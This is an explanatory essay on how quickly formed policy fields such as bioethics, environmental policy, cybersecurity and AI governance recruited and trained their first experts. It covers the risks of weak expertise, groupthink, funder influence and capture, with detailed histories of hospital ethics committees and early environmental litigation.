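# How quickly formed policy fields build expertise and what goes wrong: bioethics, environmental policy, cybersecurity and AI governance

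## What is a quickly formed policy field?

A policy field is the set of people and organisations that work on one public problem and recognise each other as doing so. Agriculture, defence and health care are long-established examples, with their own ministries, laws and university degrees. The younger fields of bioethics, environmental policy and cybersecurity took shape in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. They grew so fast that governments, hospitals and companies needed experts before there was an established way to become one. AI governance, the work on the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use AI, is now in the same position.

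Political scientists often use the term "policy field" but rarely define it. *The emergence of climate change adaptation as a new field* (Massey and Huitema, 2015) offers a testable definition, under which a field exists where laws and programmes, the government bodies that produce them, and expert knowledge inside and outside government all support one another. Expertise is usually the slowest of these to build, because a legislature can pass a law in months and open an office within a year, but a doctorate takes several years.

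### Why the jobs come first

The sociologist David Knoke, whose work Massey and Huitema summarise, listed six ingredients of a new field: focusing events, technological innovations, political entrepreneurs, a way of framing the issue, networks of people, and lasting institutions. A scandal or an invention raises a question that no existing office can answer. A scandal alone creates few jobs, and hiring picks up when there is a mandate, meaning a law or accreditation rule that requires organisations to have someone perform a task.

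Data privacy is a good example of this sequence. The field was already growing when European regulators began to require organisations to make a qualified person responsible for compliance, most famously under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, an appeal from the IAPP, the largest association of privacy professionals, says the association was unprepared for the demand that followed and estimates that the field is still short of probably tens of thousands of people worldwide. The IAPP has an interest in credentials and is arguing for more of them, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the order of events is harder to dispute.

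Organisations can also say they need experts without recruiting any. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report infographic* (2025) found that 98% of organisations expected to need more people for AI governance and to assign about ten, on average, over the following year, but only 8% were recruiting. Most of the rest presumably planned to give the work to existing staff, which is how a good deal of early expertise develops.

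### Ways in, and what can go wrong

In an old field, newcomers pass through a talent pipeline, a sequence of courses, fellowships, first jobs and promotions. People building a new field have to improvise one, and have mostly relied on fellowships, credentials and career switching.

A placement fellowship funds or arranges a fixed period of work in a government office, legislature or think tank. GovAI (2026), an AI policy think tank, took 17 people into its three-month fellowship in Washington in summer 2026. A credential is a degree, certificate or licence that others accept as evidence of competence. Credentials can also influence what schools teach. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how the John A. Hartford Foundation worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into American medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason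 to teach the subject. A career switcher enters the field after training or working in another one. FedScoop reported that the chief information officer at the US Department of Commerce also held the new post of chief AI officer. One person can use all three routes, as when a privacy lawyer earns an AI certificate and then takes a fellowship.

Speed brings four risks. The most obvious is weak expertise, where people hold jobs they don't know enough to do well. The US Department of Health and Human Services once picked a Yale undergraduate as its acting chief AI officer, according to Politico reporting cited by FedScoop. It is hard to imagine a department filling an established senior post that way, although the student's youth does not prove incompetence.

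Groupthink is agreement sustained by pressure or selection rather than evidence. Agreement alone does not show groupthink, since experts may agree because they are right. The worry arises when a field draws its members through one narrow route. For example, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that many prominent AI safety researchers credit one writer's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the work.

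Funder influence is the effect of a donor's money on what experts study, say or aim for, whether or not the money comes with explicit conditions. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of AI governance at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving describes headhunting founders for new organisations and convincing them to accept its funding, with the project reshaped around the founder's strengths and views. The funder helped decide which organisations exist without giving anyone orders.

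Capture occurs when the people meant to oversee an industry come to serve its interests, through money, career hopes or a shared outlook. An inspector who hopes to work next year for the company they inspect has a reason to go easy on it, even if no one offers a bribe. The movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it is called the revolving door. New fields are exposed to it because the industry often employs most of the people who understand the technology.

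### Three older fields and a new one

Bioethics grew out of the 1960s, when heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors were reluctant to address. The Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field, opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971. Their scholars, often theologians or philosophers by training, shaped the laws and court decisions of the next two decades. Muehlhauser describes this as a transfer of authority from doctors to bioethicists. Sociologists would call it a shift in jurisdiction, which is a profession's accepted claim to be the authority on a kind of question.

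Environmental policy had older roots in conservation, but its modern American form dates from a few years around 1970. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970. The environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969 and 88 by the mid-1980s.

Cybersecurity has no single founding law, but a convenient starting date is November 1988. That month the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet, and the US Defense Department responded by funding a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Regulation now drives much of the hiring. In a survey reported by the trade magazine Intelligent CISO, the share of organisations saying that regulatory directives affected their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. The rise is so steep that a change in the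 sample or the question may explain part of it.

AI governance is about a decade old as an organised activity. GovAI, one of its first think tanks, started at Yale University in 2016. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and federal hiring followed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Many of the newer recruits fared worse. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, so many of the people in those jobs were still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the mass firings began in February 2025.

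### What Muehlhauser found

Field-building is spending meant to enlarge a field rather than to achieve one policy outcome. A foundation does this when it endows a professorship in environmental law, but not when it pays for a campaign to pass a single bill. Muehlhauser's study is among the few attempts to assess, across several fields, whether such spending works.

The study came from an interested party. Muehlhauser wrote it as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for its own funding of work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* page lists the study as in-house work, separate from the case studies that the funder bought from outside historians. Muehlhauser later led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance, the field that his history was meant to inform. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing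 Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney was taking over the American part of that portfolio, while Muehlhauser's team concentrated on international policy. A grantmaker is not a neutral judge of whether grants work, but that is no reason to discard the study, and Muehlhauser is unusually frank about its weaknesses.

He gathered candidates from earlier collections of philanthropic case studies, from colleagues and from his own knowledge. He chose mostly by how closely a case resembled the young field of AI risk research, as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good histories were available. The published version covers bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

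He describes his study of bioethics as fairly thorough. He covered the other fields more quickly and impressionistically, mostly without citing particular sources, and he warns that his impressions of them are even more likely to be mistaken. For the conservative legal movement, he wanted to spend less than ten hours. Environmentalism, which is at least as useful a comparison for AI governance as bioethics, also got the quicker treatment.

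His main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a field, and that "those methods often work". For an academic field, these are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. His standard example is geriatrics. By 2012 the Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training and research in the care of older patients. Some disappointed, but he has little doubt that the American field would have grown much more slowly without the grants. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, grew in similar ways. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Manne also ran seminars for judges, which 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990.

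The word "often" matters because some attempts failed. Conservative donors also paid for a first generation of public-interest law firms, which organised themselves by region, stayed close to local businesses and won little of importance. The donors changed course only after a blunt report by Michael Horowitz in 1980. Muehlhauser also found that fields differ greatly in who funds them, how actively the funders steer, and how much of the growth comes from the field's own efforts. He did not count how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded, so the finding gives no success rate. It supports the more modest conclusion that there is probably no secret technique that earlier funders missed.

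### Two fields that stayed small

Muehlhauser's examples of stunted growth are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. When he wrote, companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects with tiny machines that bond atoms one at a time. Its originator, Eric Drexler, had promoted it since the mid-1980s, but when the US government put its national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, the money went to more feasible chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had little part in the programme.

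Muehlhauser noticed the same pattern in both fields. Advocates courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of the neighbouring scientists they might have recruited, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. Those scientists then shut them out. By one account, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. A cryonicist wrote that account, as Muehlhauser points out.

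Bioethics newcomers could move into medical ethics because doctors had left it largely unattended, whereas cryobiologists and chemists resisted cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. But Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain that any of this had much effect. Cryonics and nanotechnology may have stayed small simply because scientists doubted, with reason, that frozen people could be revived or that the tiny machines could work. The two cases are also an imperfect warning for policy fields, because no law ever required anyone to employ a cryonicist. Still, philanthropists sustained both fields for decades, which shows that money may not produce much growth without a mandate or acceptance from neighbouring experts.

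### How far the comparison can carry

Successful fields are overrepresented in this history. One of Muehlhauser's starting lists came through a page called "Philanthropy's Success Stories", and his preference for cases with good histories favours successes further, because few people write books about fields that never got going. A programme that appears in every success may have appeared in just as many forgotten failures. Later work did not settle the matter. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment studied technological research fields, but they call their causal explanations speculative attempts by non-experts.

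Most of the evidence is also American and may not apply elsewhere. Bioethics became a powerful new profession in the United States but not in Europe. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, argues that European countries faced the same medical inventions but that their medical societies never gave up authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role.

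Massey and Huitema asked policy makers in 27 European countries about adaptation to climate change and found signs of a new policy field in 15. On a five-point scale of importance, respondents in those 15 countries gave pressure from senior officials and ministries an average of 3.43, public and civil-society pressure 3.20, and the workings of existing institutions 2.90. This is limited evidence from outside the United States that small groups of insiders get fields started. The differences are small, however, and the 53 people who answered were themselves insiders, who may well overrate the influence of people like them. The Netherlands also had one of the highest scores for pressure from senior officials and ministries, but the weakest sign of a field among the 15.

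The hardest problem is that outside events may explain a field's growth better than any programme does. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution deserved more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave early money to many environmental groups in those years, but because opinion was moving so fast, a fellowship or grant could easily look more effective than it was. Muehlhauser judges that the environmental movement's success was relatively "organic" and even accidental. Its major organisations had almost no part in passing the National Environmental Policy Act, which later became one of their most important tools.

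## Where did the first bioethicists come from?

The first bioethicists all came from other careers, most of them in theology, philosophy or law, because nobody could yet train in bioethics. American universities set up graduate programmes in the field only in the 1980s. By then, the first bioethicists had advised Congress, helped write the rules for research on human subjects and taken over much of the ethics teaching in medical schools.

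Before that, medical ethics belonged to doctors, and much of it concerned manners. The pharmacologist Chauncey Leake complained about this in 1927, when he reissued Thomas Percival's *Medical Ethics* of 1803, the model for the American Medical Association's first code. Leake thought Percival had written a book of etiquette, on how doctors should behave towards one another and their patients, and he asked philosophers to take up the subject properly. The National Academies' *Systematic Approaches To Bioethics* credits Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopal theologian, with the first serious response, a book on euthanasia, truth-telling, abortion and contraception published a quarter of a century later.

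Theologians took up bioethics sooner than philosophers did, since many of them already worked within church traditions that took definite moral positions. After the Second World War, moral philosophers in Britain and America mostly studied what words like "right" and "good" mean, and left it to others to say which actions were right. Civil rights and the Vietnam War drew some philosophers into practical questions during the 1960s, just as medicine was producing new ones. Still, as late as 1977 the philosopher R. M. Hare wrote that the main contribution philosophers could make to medical ethics, and perhaps the only one, was to clarify "tricky words".

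One of the new questions came up in Seattle. The physician Belding Scribner had devised a permanent shunt that let patients with kidney failure have dialysis repeatedly and live indefinitely. His hospital opened 17 outpatient places, and far more people needed one. Doctors could say who needed dialysis, but Scribner saw that medicine could not settle which of those patients should get it. In an early case of a doctor giving up such a decision, he left it to a committee of one surgeon and several lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader. They considered each candidate's income, marital status, education and future potential. When the press reported on their work in 1962, critics named them the God Committee. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, treats the episode as a forerunner of later hospital committees.

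### Did American doctors leave a vacuum?

Robert Baker, whose history Muehlhauser largely follows, blames the American Medical Association (AMA) for the medical profession's loss of authority over medical ethics, which Scribner's choice alone doesn't explain. From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA presented its principles as standards by which each doctor could judge his own conduct. It therefore had no authoritative positions to bring to government when dialysis, transplants and research scandals became public issues. It was also busy opposing Medicare, Medicaid and the racial integration of medicine. Legislators and judges needed advice, so they turned to theologians, lawyers and philosophers. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol left room for cola.

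If Baker is right, outsiders should have stayed marginal wherever organised medicine kept control of ethics. The Dutch negotiations over euthanasia fit this prediction, but they are a weak test of it because a government used to settling policy with organised interest groups might have gone to the doctors first anyway.

Britain had the same new medical technology as the United States and a research scandal of its own. In 1967 the physician Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which described how researchers had put hospital patients through dangerous procedures without their knowledge. He wanted a law requiring a committee with at least one outsider to vet every research project. Ministers answered that ethical questions were for the profession to consider. According to Baker, the National Health Service also quietly kept older patients off dialysis, without the public argument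 seen in Seattle. As Baker says, new technology and scandal were evidently not enough to produce bioethicists.

But British doctors also kept their authority partly because few other people were competing for it. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) describes a general reluctance to interfere. In a 1957 negligence case, the judge sided with the doctors because they had followed standard medical practice, and courts used that test for decades. Most philosophers thought that giving moral advice was not their job. Some theologians did want to be involved, because church attendance was falling and they were looking for a new role, but they promised to leave the decisions to doctors.

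British doctors then lost their monopoly anyway. From 1979, Conservative and later Labour governments wanted professions to answer to outsiders. The philosopher Mary Warnock and the lawyer Ian Kennedy, who had come across bioethics while teaching in the United States, became prominent public authorities, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics opened in 1991. The change was incomplete. In March 1989 a health minister told Parliament that medical ethics were "a matter for the professions concerned" (Hansard, 1989). Still, the British case suggests that a profession can lose authority over an area it has not neglected, if politicians stop trusting professions to supervise themselves. In Singapore, the state promoted bioethics in the 1990s to reassure foreign biomedical investors. Baker's vacuum probably helps to explain why outsiders gained authority so early and so completely in the United States,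 but bioethicists emerged in other countries without one.

### How visitors became specialists

A theologian who wrote one essay on transplants could easily go back to teaching theology, but two research centres gave such people a reason to keep working in bioethics.

Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969, under the name Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences. Their money came mainly from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. Callahan later recalled that they had expected a staff of four or five at most and were astounded by how quickly the centre grew. Its staff posts let a few people work on medical ethics full time. A visiting scholars programme let others try the work without giving up a university job, and workshops brought people from different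 disciplines together. The centre also started a journal, *The Hastings Center Report*, which gave people working on medical ethics somewhere to publish and soon became the field's leading journal.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics grew faster. The obstetrician André Hellegers and the politician Sargent Shriver set it up at Georgetown University in Washington, with $1.35 million from the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation. Histories date its opening to 1970 or 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, who presumably took their degrees in older subjects such as philosophy. The staff built a large research library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of bioethics. This work was valuable because the relevant writing was scattered across medical, legal, philosophical and religious publications, and a newcomer trained in one of those subjects would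 have struggled to find the rest.

Funders also backed smaller efforts. In 1972 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health. A year later it paid for the first full programme in a medical school, at the University of Wisconsin. The Russell Sage Foundation supported the Society for Health and Human Values, which had grown out of a Methodist and Presbyterian discussion group.

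Muehlhauser roughly estimates the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Even the top of that range is a small fraction of what the Hartford Foundation later spent on geriatrics, although inflation exaggerates the gap. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but admits this is hard to know. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom he quotes, think it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without foundation and federal money. Because some of the money was federal, private philanthropy doesn't deserve all the credit on either view.

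### Congress needed ethicists

In 1972 the *New York Times* revealed that, in the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service had followed Black men with untreated syphilis for 40 years. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Senator Edward Kennedy, its main champion, wanted policy to come from ethicists, theologians and lawyers as well as doctors. The law limited scientists and doctors to five of the 11 seats, which left a majority for people from outside medicine.

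Few of the commission's 11 members were bioethicists, and only two had trained in theological ethics. Bioethicists had more influence through the work the commission gave them than as members. It hired a philosopher as a consultant almost at once, and over four years it asked many other philosophers and theologians for papers on particular topics. The National Academies credit the commission with recruiting scholars who would otherwise have stayed in more speculative work, and call it the most important stimulus to academic bioethics.

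The commission's best-known product was the *Belmont Report* of 1978, which set out three principles for researchers to follow: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The main author was Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher whom the Kennedy Institute had hired about five years earlier. Foundation money had paid for an institute where a philosopher could specialise in medical ethics, and the government commission then gave his ideas official authority.

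A second body, the President's Commission, began work in January 1980. According to its *Summing Up* (1983), it published eleven volumes in three years, nine of them reports. Among other questions, it considered when doctors may stop treatment that keeps a patient alive, and its answer led many hospitals to set up ethics committees.

### What the doctors objected to

Many doctors resented the newcomers. They argued that nobody could think properly about medical ethics without knowing medicine, and some seem to have believed that medical knowledge was enough. Doctors and scientists who testified at early hearings held by Senator Walter Mondale tended to play down the need for further ethical analysis. The British lawyer Cecil Clothier told Pappworth he worried that fear of prosecution might stop doctors from trying a new drug on a dying patient after everything else had failed.

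Callahan replied that people no longer believed that "a good training in medicine" led to "good ethical decisions". The Seattle case supports his view. Scribner's colleagues could estimate how much dialysis would help each candidate, but their training gave them no way to decide whether a parent should come before a single person.

Clinical skill does not settle moral questions, but neither does a degree in theology, and the facts also matter a great deal. In 1975 Karen Quinlan, who was 21, permanently lost consciousness, and her parents asked the hospital to turn off her respirator. The New Jersey Supreme Court supported them in 1976, on condition that the hospital consult an "ethics committee". But the judges asked this committee whether she had any reasonable chance of waking up, which is a medical question. The state's medical societies and hospital association later called such bodies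 prognosis committees, which was more accurate. The President's Commission had the opposite problem, because philosophers made a case for compensating research subjects, others objected on grounds of cost and feasibility, and nobody made clear how such facts fitted into the moral argument. The doctors were right that outsiders needed medical knowledge, but their case was much weaker if they thought that medical knowledge was enough.

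### New courses needed teachers

In 1972 researchers asked 102 American medical schools about their ethics teaching, and 94 replied. None required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen didn't teach it, and 56 touched on it in courses such as legal medicine or psychiatry. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required students to take an ethics course in their first two years.

Medical schools began appointing ethics teachers in the late 1960s and mostly chose philosophers and theologians. These teachers published largely in medical journals, so they had to replace the vocabulary of their old disciplines with language that doctors would read. Doctors had written no textbooks for the required ethics courses, so instructors often used the textbook that Beauchamp had written with the theologian James Childress.

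No national rule seems to have forced the schools to act, since the Association of American Medical Colleges did not make ethics a learning goal until 1998. Renée Fox gives a plausible explanation in Dædalus' *Bioethics and Beyond* (1999). In her account, medical educators had wanted for decades to teach students something beyond biology. They chose psychiatry and the social sciences in the 1950s, then community medicine for a few years in the 1960s, and turned to bioethics from about 1970.

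### How fast did hospital committees spread?

Histories often say that only a few percent of American hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983 and that 60% had one by 1985. For the 1983 figure, *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2016) gives 1% and Baker gives 4.3%, though both numbers come from the same survey.

The psychiatrist Stuart Youngner and his colleagues conducted the survey for the President's Commission, which published the results in *Hospital Ethics Committees* alongside a model law by Mary Beth Prosnitz. They telephoned 602 hospitals, oversampling large ones because they expected to find more committees there. Of the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds, 17 (4.3%) had a committee. None of the 202 smaller hospitals did. Because most American hospitals were small, the team reweighted the results and estimated that about 1% of all hospitals, or fewer than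 80 nationwide, had a committee. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, gives 3% for the same survey, but that is the unweighted share of the sample (17 of 602), not an estimate for all American hospitals. Heitman also dates the survey to 1982, a year before its publication.

Heitman traces the 60% figure to a different series, from a society within the American Hospital Association, which found committees in 26% of responding hospitals in 1983 and 60% in 1985. A reported jump from 1% to 60% therefore combines two surveys that used different methods. Youngner and colleagues counted only committees that could take part in a particular patient's case before the final decision on life support, and after checking, they excluded eight of the 25 hospitals that had first seemed to qualify. The society may have been less strict, and hospitals with a committee were probably more willing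 to reply.

The fairer comparison is therefore 26% to 60% in two years. That rise is still very fast, and it is odd because the number of nonteaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between the two rounds. The long-term trend is much clearer. Aulisio reports that more than 90% of hospitals had committees by the late 1990s.

### Mandates, and the threat of one

An accreditation rule helps explain the later growth. From January 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required them to have a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues, and a hospital's Medicare payments depended on meeting the commission's standards. But if the 1985 survey is even roughly right, many hospitals had set up committees years earlier.

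Much of the early pressure to form hospital ethics committees came from the threat of federal control. In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination against the handicapped. The American Hospital Association, the AMA and the American Academy of Pediatrics sued to overturn them, and the hospitals' and paediatricians' associations argued that local review would work better than federal oversight. The three groups won in 1984. Congress then passed a compromise law, which Heitman reads as requiring review committees in hospitals with intensive care for newborns, but Hoffmann (1993), in *Evaluating Ethics Committees*, says the resulting regulations only encouraged them. Also in 1984, the AMA, which had earlier opposed ethics committees, called for voluntary ones. Hospitals could expect more outside interference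 if they did nothing, which made setting up a committee attractive.

Comparing states gives a better idea of what a mandate adds. In 1982, seven of the 17 committees that Youngner's team found were in New Jersey, where the Quinlan ruling applied. Maryland passed a law in 1987 requiring hospitals to have committees, and two years later 55 of the 63 hospitals surveyed there (87%) had one. In neighbouring Virginia, which had no such law, 29 of 114 hospitals (25%) did. But Washington, DC, had no such law either, and 14 of its 18 hospitals had a committee. Hospital size may explain some of these differences, since hospitals with fewer than 250 beds were unlikely to have a committee.

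### Who sat on the committees?

There were never enough trained bioethicists to meet demand. If 60% of the country's roughly 6,200 hospitals had an ethics committee in 1985, and each committee had eight members (the median in Youngner's survey), there were about 30,000 seats to fill. A decade earlier, the Kennedy Institute, one of the two main centres, had 20 full-time scholars. Even in the mid-1990s, only about a dozen graduate programmes offered degrees in bioethics.

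No one planned for trained people to fill the seats on hospital committees. Prosnitz proposed a committee of nine, none of them an ethicist: two physicians, a psychiatrist, a lawyer, an administrator, a social worker, a member of the clergy, an advocate for patients and a representative of the community. Doctors made up about 57% of the members of the 17 committees of 1982, even as they were losing their authority over medical ethics in Washington. Three of the committees consisted entirely of doctors, and fourteen included at least one member of the clergy.

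Hospitals had little reason to hire a specialist, because the committees in the survey reviewed only about one case a year on average, and the busiest reviewed 2.25. Committees created some consulting work for bioethicists, but most members had another full-time job and had to learn ethics as they went along. Heitman found that even in established committees, members could be unsure what the committee was for and whether they knew enough ethics, law or medicine to serve on it. She expected that hospitals that set up a committee mainly to satisfy the accreditors would not have an active one for some time.

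Hoffmann was surprised that legislators, judges and accreditors had embraced the committees with so little evidence that they improved decisions. Much of the early evidence came from the people who ran them. In Youngner's survey, the chairs all answered positively about their committees' effectiveness, although three of the 17 committees had not yet reviewed a case.

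## Who filled the jobs that environmental law created?

Most of the first people to fill these jobs already did related work. Government scientists and engineers moved to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, when President Nixon merged their offices into it. Lawyers left private firms and prosecutors' offices to sue polluters and the government. The work was steadier than in bioethics. A hospital ethics committee might see one case a year, but as long as a pollution law is in force, people have to set limits, write permits, inspect factories and go to court.

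Congress passed or rewrote many of the main environmental laws between 1969 and 1976, and the laws called for different skills. Carrying out the Clean Air Act required health researchers to estimate how much of a pollutant people can safely breathe, and engineers who knew how far a factory or car maker could cut its emissions. The clean water law of 1972 required permits for discharges and paid for sewage plants, which created work for civil engineers. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 created demand for biologists, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 created demand for chemists and toxicologists. Demand for economists grew most later, when presidents ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Many of the jobs were outside Washington because states do much of the permitting and inspection under federal pollution laws, as the Congressional Research Service's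 *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains.

### The impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 spread environmental work more widely than the pollution laws did, because it applied to every federal agency, including those that built roads and dams. Most of the act declares general goals, but Section 102 requires agencies to attach a "detailed statement" of environmental effects to any proposal for a major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Congress did not define a major action or a significant effect. The section also requires agencies to plan with an "interdisciplinary approach" that draws on the natural and social sciences, so an agency staffed mainly by engineers had a legal reason to look for biologists and sociologists.

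Judges made it harder for agencies to treat the statement as a formality. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, told its licensing boards that they could ignore most environmental questions unless somebody raised them. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental effects itself, whether or not anyone objected. Environmental groups had already used NEPA, together with an older law on pipeline routes, to win a temporary injunction against the Alaska oil pipeline in 1970. They held up the project for more than three years. An agency that wrote a thin statement now risked a long delay, so hiring a few more biologists seemed worth the money.

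Some agencies hired their own specialists, and others paid consulting firms to write the environmental impact statements, sometimes at the developer's expense. Rules issued in 1978 required every statement to list its preparers, with their qualifications and disciplines. The number of people who did this work is hard to estimate because they were scattered across agencies and firms, and many of them wrote statements for only part of the year.

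Critics of NEPA argue that it drew talent into paperwork. The law requires an agency to examine a project's environmental effects, but not to choose the least harmful option. An agency worried about lawsuits has reason to pay a biologist to describe a marsh at length, even if the description won't change where a road is built. One lawyer, who had been a Sierra Club chapter leader around 1970, complained in a comment on the legal review site Jotwell that environmental law firms had turned NEPA into an expensive obstacle to almost all development. *Beyond "Big Government"*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that the same procedures apply to projects that would prevent environmental harm.

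NEPA's defenders can reply that the specialists mattered more than the documents. A biologist who works for a highway agency can suggest a different route before anyone has drafted a statement, and the risk of a lawsuit gives the engineers a reason to listen. This influence is hard to measure because a plan that an agency drops early never gets an impact statement. Specialists probably have a fair chance of changing a project if they join at the planning stage, but a consultant hired after the agency has decided can do little except document the decision.

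The demand for these specialists also depends on how strictly judges read the law. Lazarus (2025) writes that for about five decades, courts and legislatures mostly settled conflicts between environmental laws and older areas of law by making the older law more accommodating. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an impact statement needs to cover. Lazarus sees this and other recent rulings as a possible "unraveling" of environmental protection law more broadly. If courts rarely reject thin statements, agencies have less reason to employ people who can write thorough ones, even though Congress has left the basic requirement in place.

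### Lawyers who chose to sue

The jobs of the lawyers who brought the early cases existed before Congress passed most of the environmental laws of the 1970s. Sabin (2015), in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, dates the most prominent litigation groups to between 1967 and 1971. They included the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Center for Law and Social Policy and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund. The Ford Foundation supplied most of their money.

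These groups could build on a 1965 ruling in which a federal appeals court allowed opponents of a power plant to challenge its licence on scenic and recreational grounds. The utility Consolidated Edison wanted to build the plant at Storm King Mountain, on the Hudson River. The opponents' lawyer, David Sive, later helped found NRDC. He came to doubt that any field of law had ever developed so "explosively and dramatically".

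Several founders had tried corporate law and disliked it. John Adams left a job as a federal prosecutor to become NRDC's first director. He remembered getting through his time in corporate practice by starting a softball team and taking on legal aid cases. James Gustave Speth and fellow Yale law students began planning an environmental law group of their own. Frank Barry, who saw their CVs in 1968, told Speth that they were "too good for the big law firms". The Ford Foundation then insisted that the students join forces with Adams and the New York lawyers who had hired him, two of whom were prominent Wall Street Republicans.

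The Center for Law and Social Policy recruited from similar places. Its founders Charles Halpern, Bruce Terris and Geoffrey Cowan all studied at Harvard, and Halpern and Cowan also had law degrees from Yale. James Moorman joined them from the Justice Department and already knew Adams from Duke Law School. Moorman later worked for the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund and then returned to the Justice Department, in the division that handled land and natural resources, so experience of suing the government could evidently lead back to a job inside it.

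Sabin argues that lawyers with such credentials would probably have joined a government agency in the 1930s. By the late 1960s, many of them thought that agencies were slow, closed to the public and too friendly to the industries they regulated, and the Vietnam War had deepened their distrust. They had also watched the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union win social change through the courts. They wanted to make government work better from outside. Some of Sabin's evidence for these motives comes from memoirs and from interviews he conducted more than 40 years later, when the founders had good reason to remember themselves as idealists. But he also used letters and grant proposals from the time.

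Sabin argues that this choice helped weaken confidence in government, because the lawyers attacked federal agencies from one side while conservatives attacked them from the other. He also argues that the lawyers' lawsuits alienated working-class voters from the Democratic Party by threatening construction jobs. It's less clear that the choice left the agencies short of staff, because the EPA's workforce more than doubled during the 1970s.

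At first, a few lawyers handled much of the litigation. *Natural Resources Defense Council Is Founded* (Yearley, 2023) cites a count in which NRDC's Richard Ayres filed 35 of the first 40 lawsuits under the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act. NRDC began much like a traditional law firm, with senior lawyers working as partners. Yearley describes it as a group of lawyers and scientists from the start, but SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council* (2016), an entry in a catalogue of archives, dates its first staff scientists to 1973. NRDC therefore presumably relied on outsiders for most of its scientific expertise in its first three years.

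Environmental groups could win a case and still have to pay their own lawyers. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to make the Alaska pipeline's owners cover the groups' legal fees for more than 4,000 hours of work. The groups needed donors, and NRDC had begun to recruit members, reaching 18,000 by 1974. Meanwhile, environmental law was becoming a speciality that other lawyers could enter. Yearley notes that a summary of the country's environmental laws filled 33 pages of the *Environmental Law Reporter* in 1971, but hundreds by the early 2000s.

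### From two lobbyists to 88

The number of full-time environmental lobbyists rose from two in 1969 to 88 in the mid-1980s. By 1975, the twelve leading organisations already employed 40. Muehlhauser takes these figures from a 1991 study by Mitchell and colleagues. *Soviet-American Dialogue in the Social Sciences* reports almost 90 lobbyists in 1985, but it also relies on Mitchell, so it does not confirm the number independently. The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16* provides better support, reporting that the Sierra Club's Washington office grew from one full-time employee in 1970 to 17 about 16 years later.

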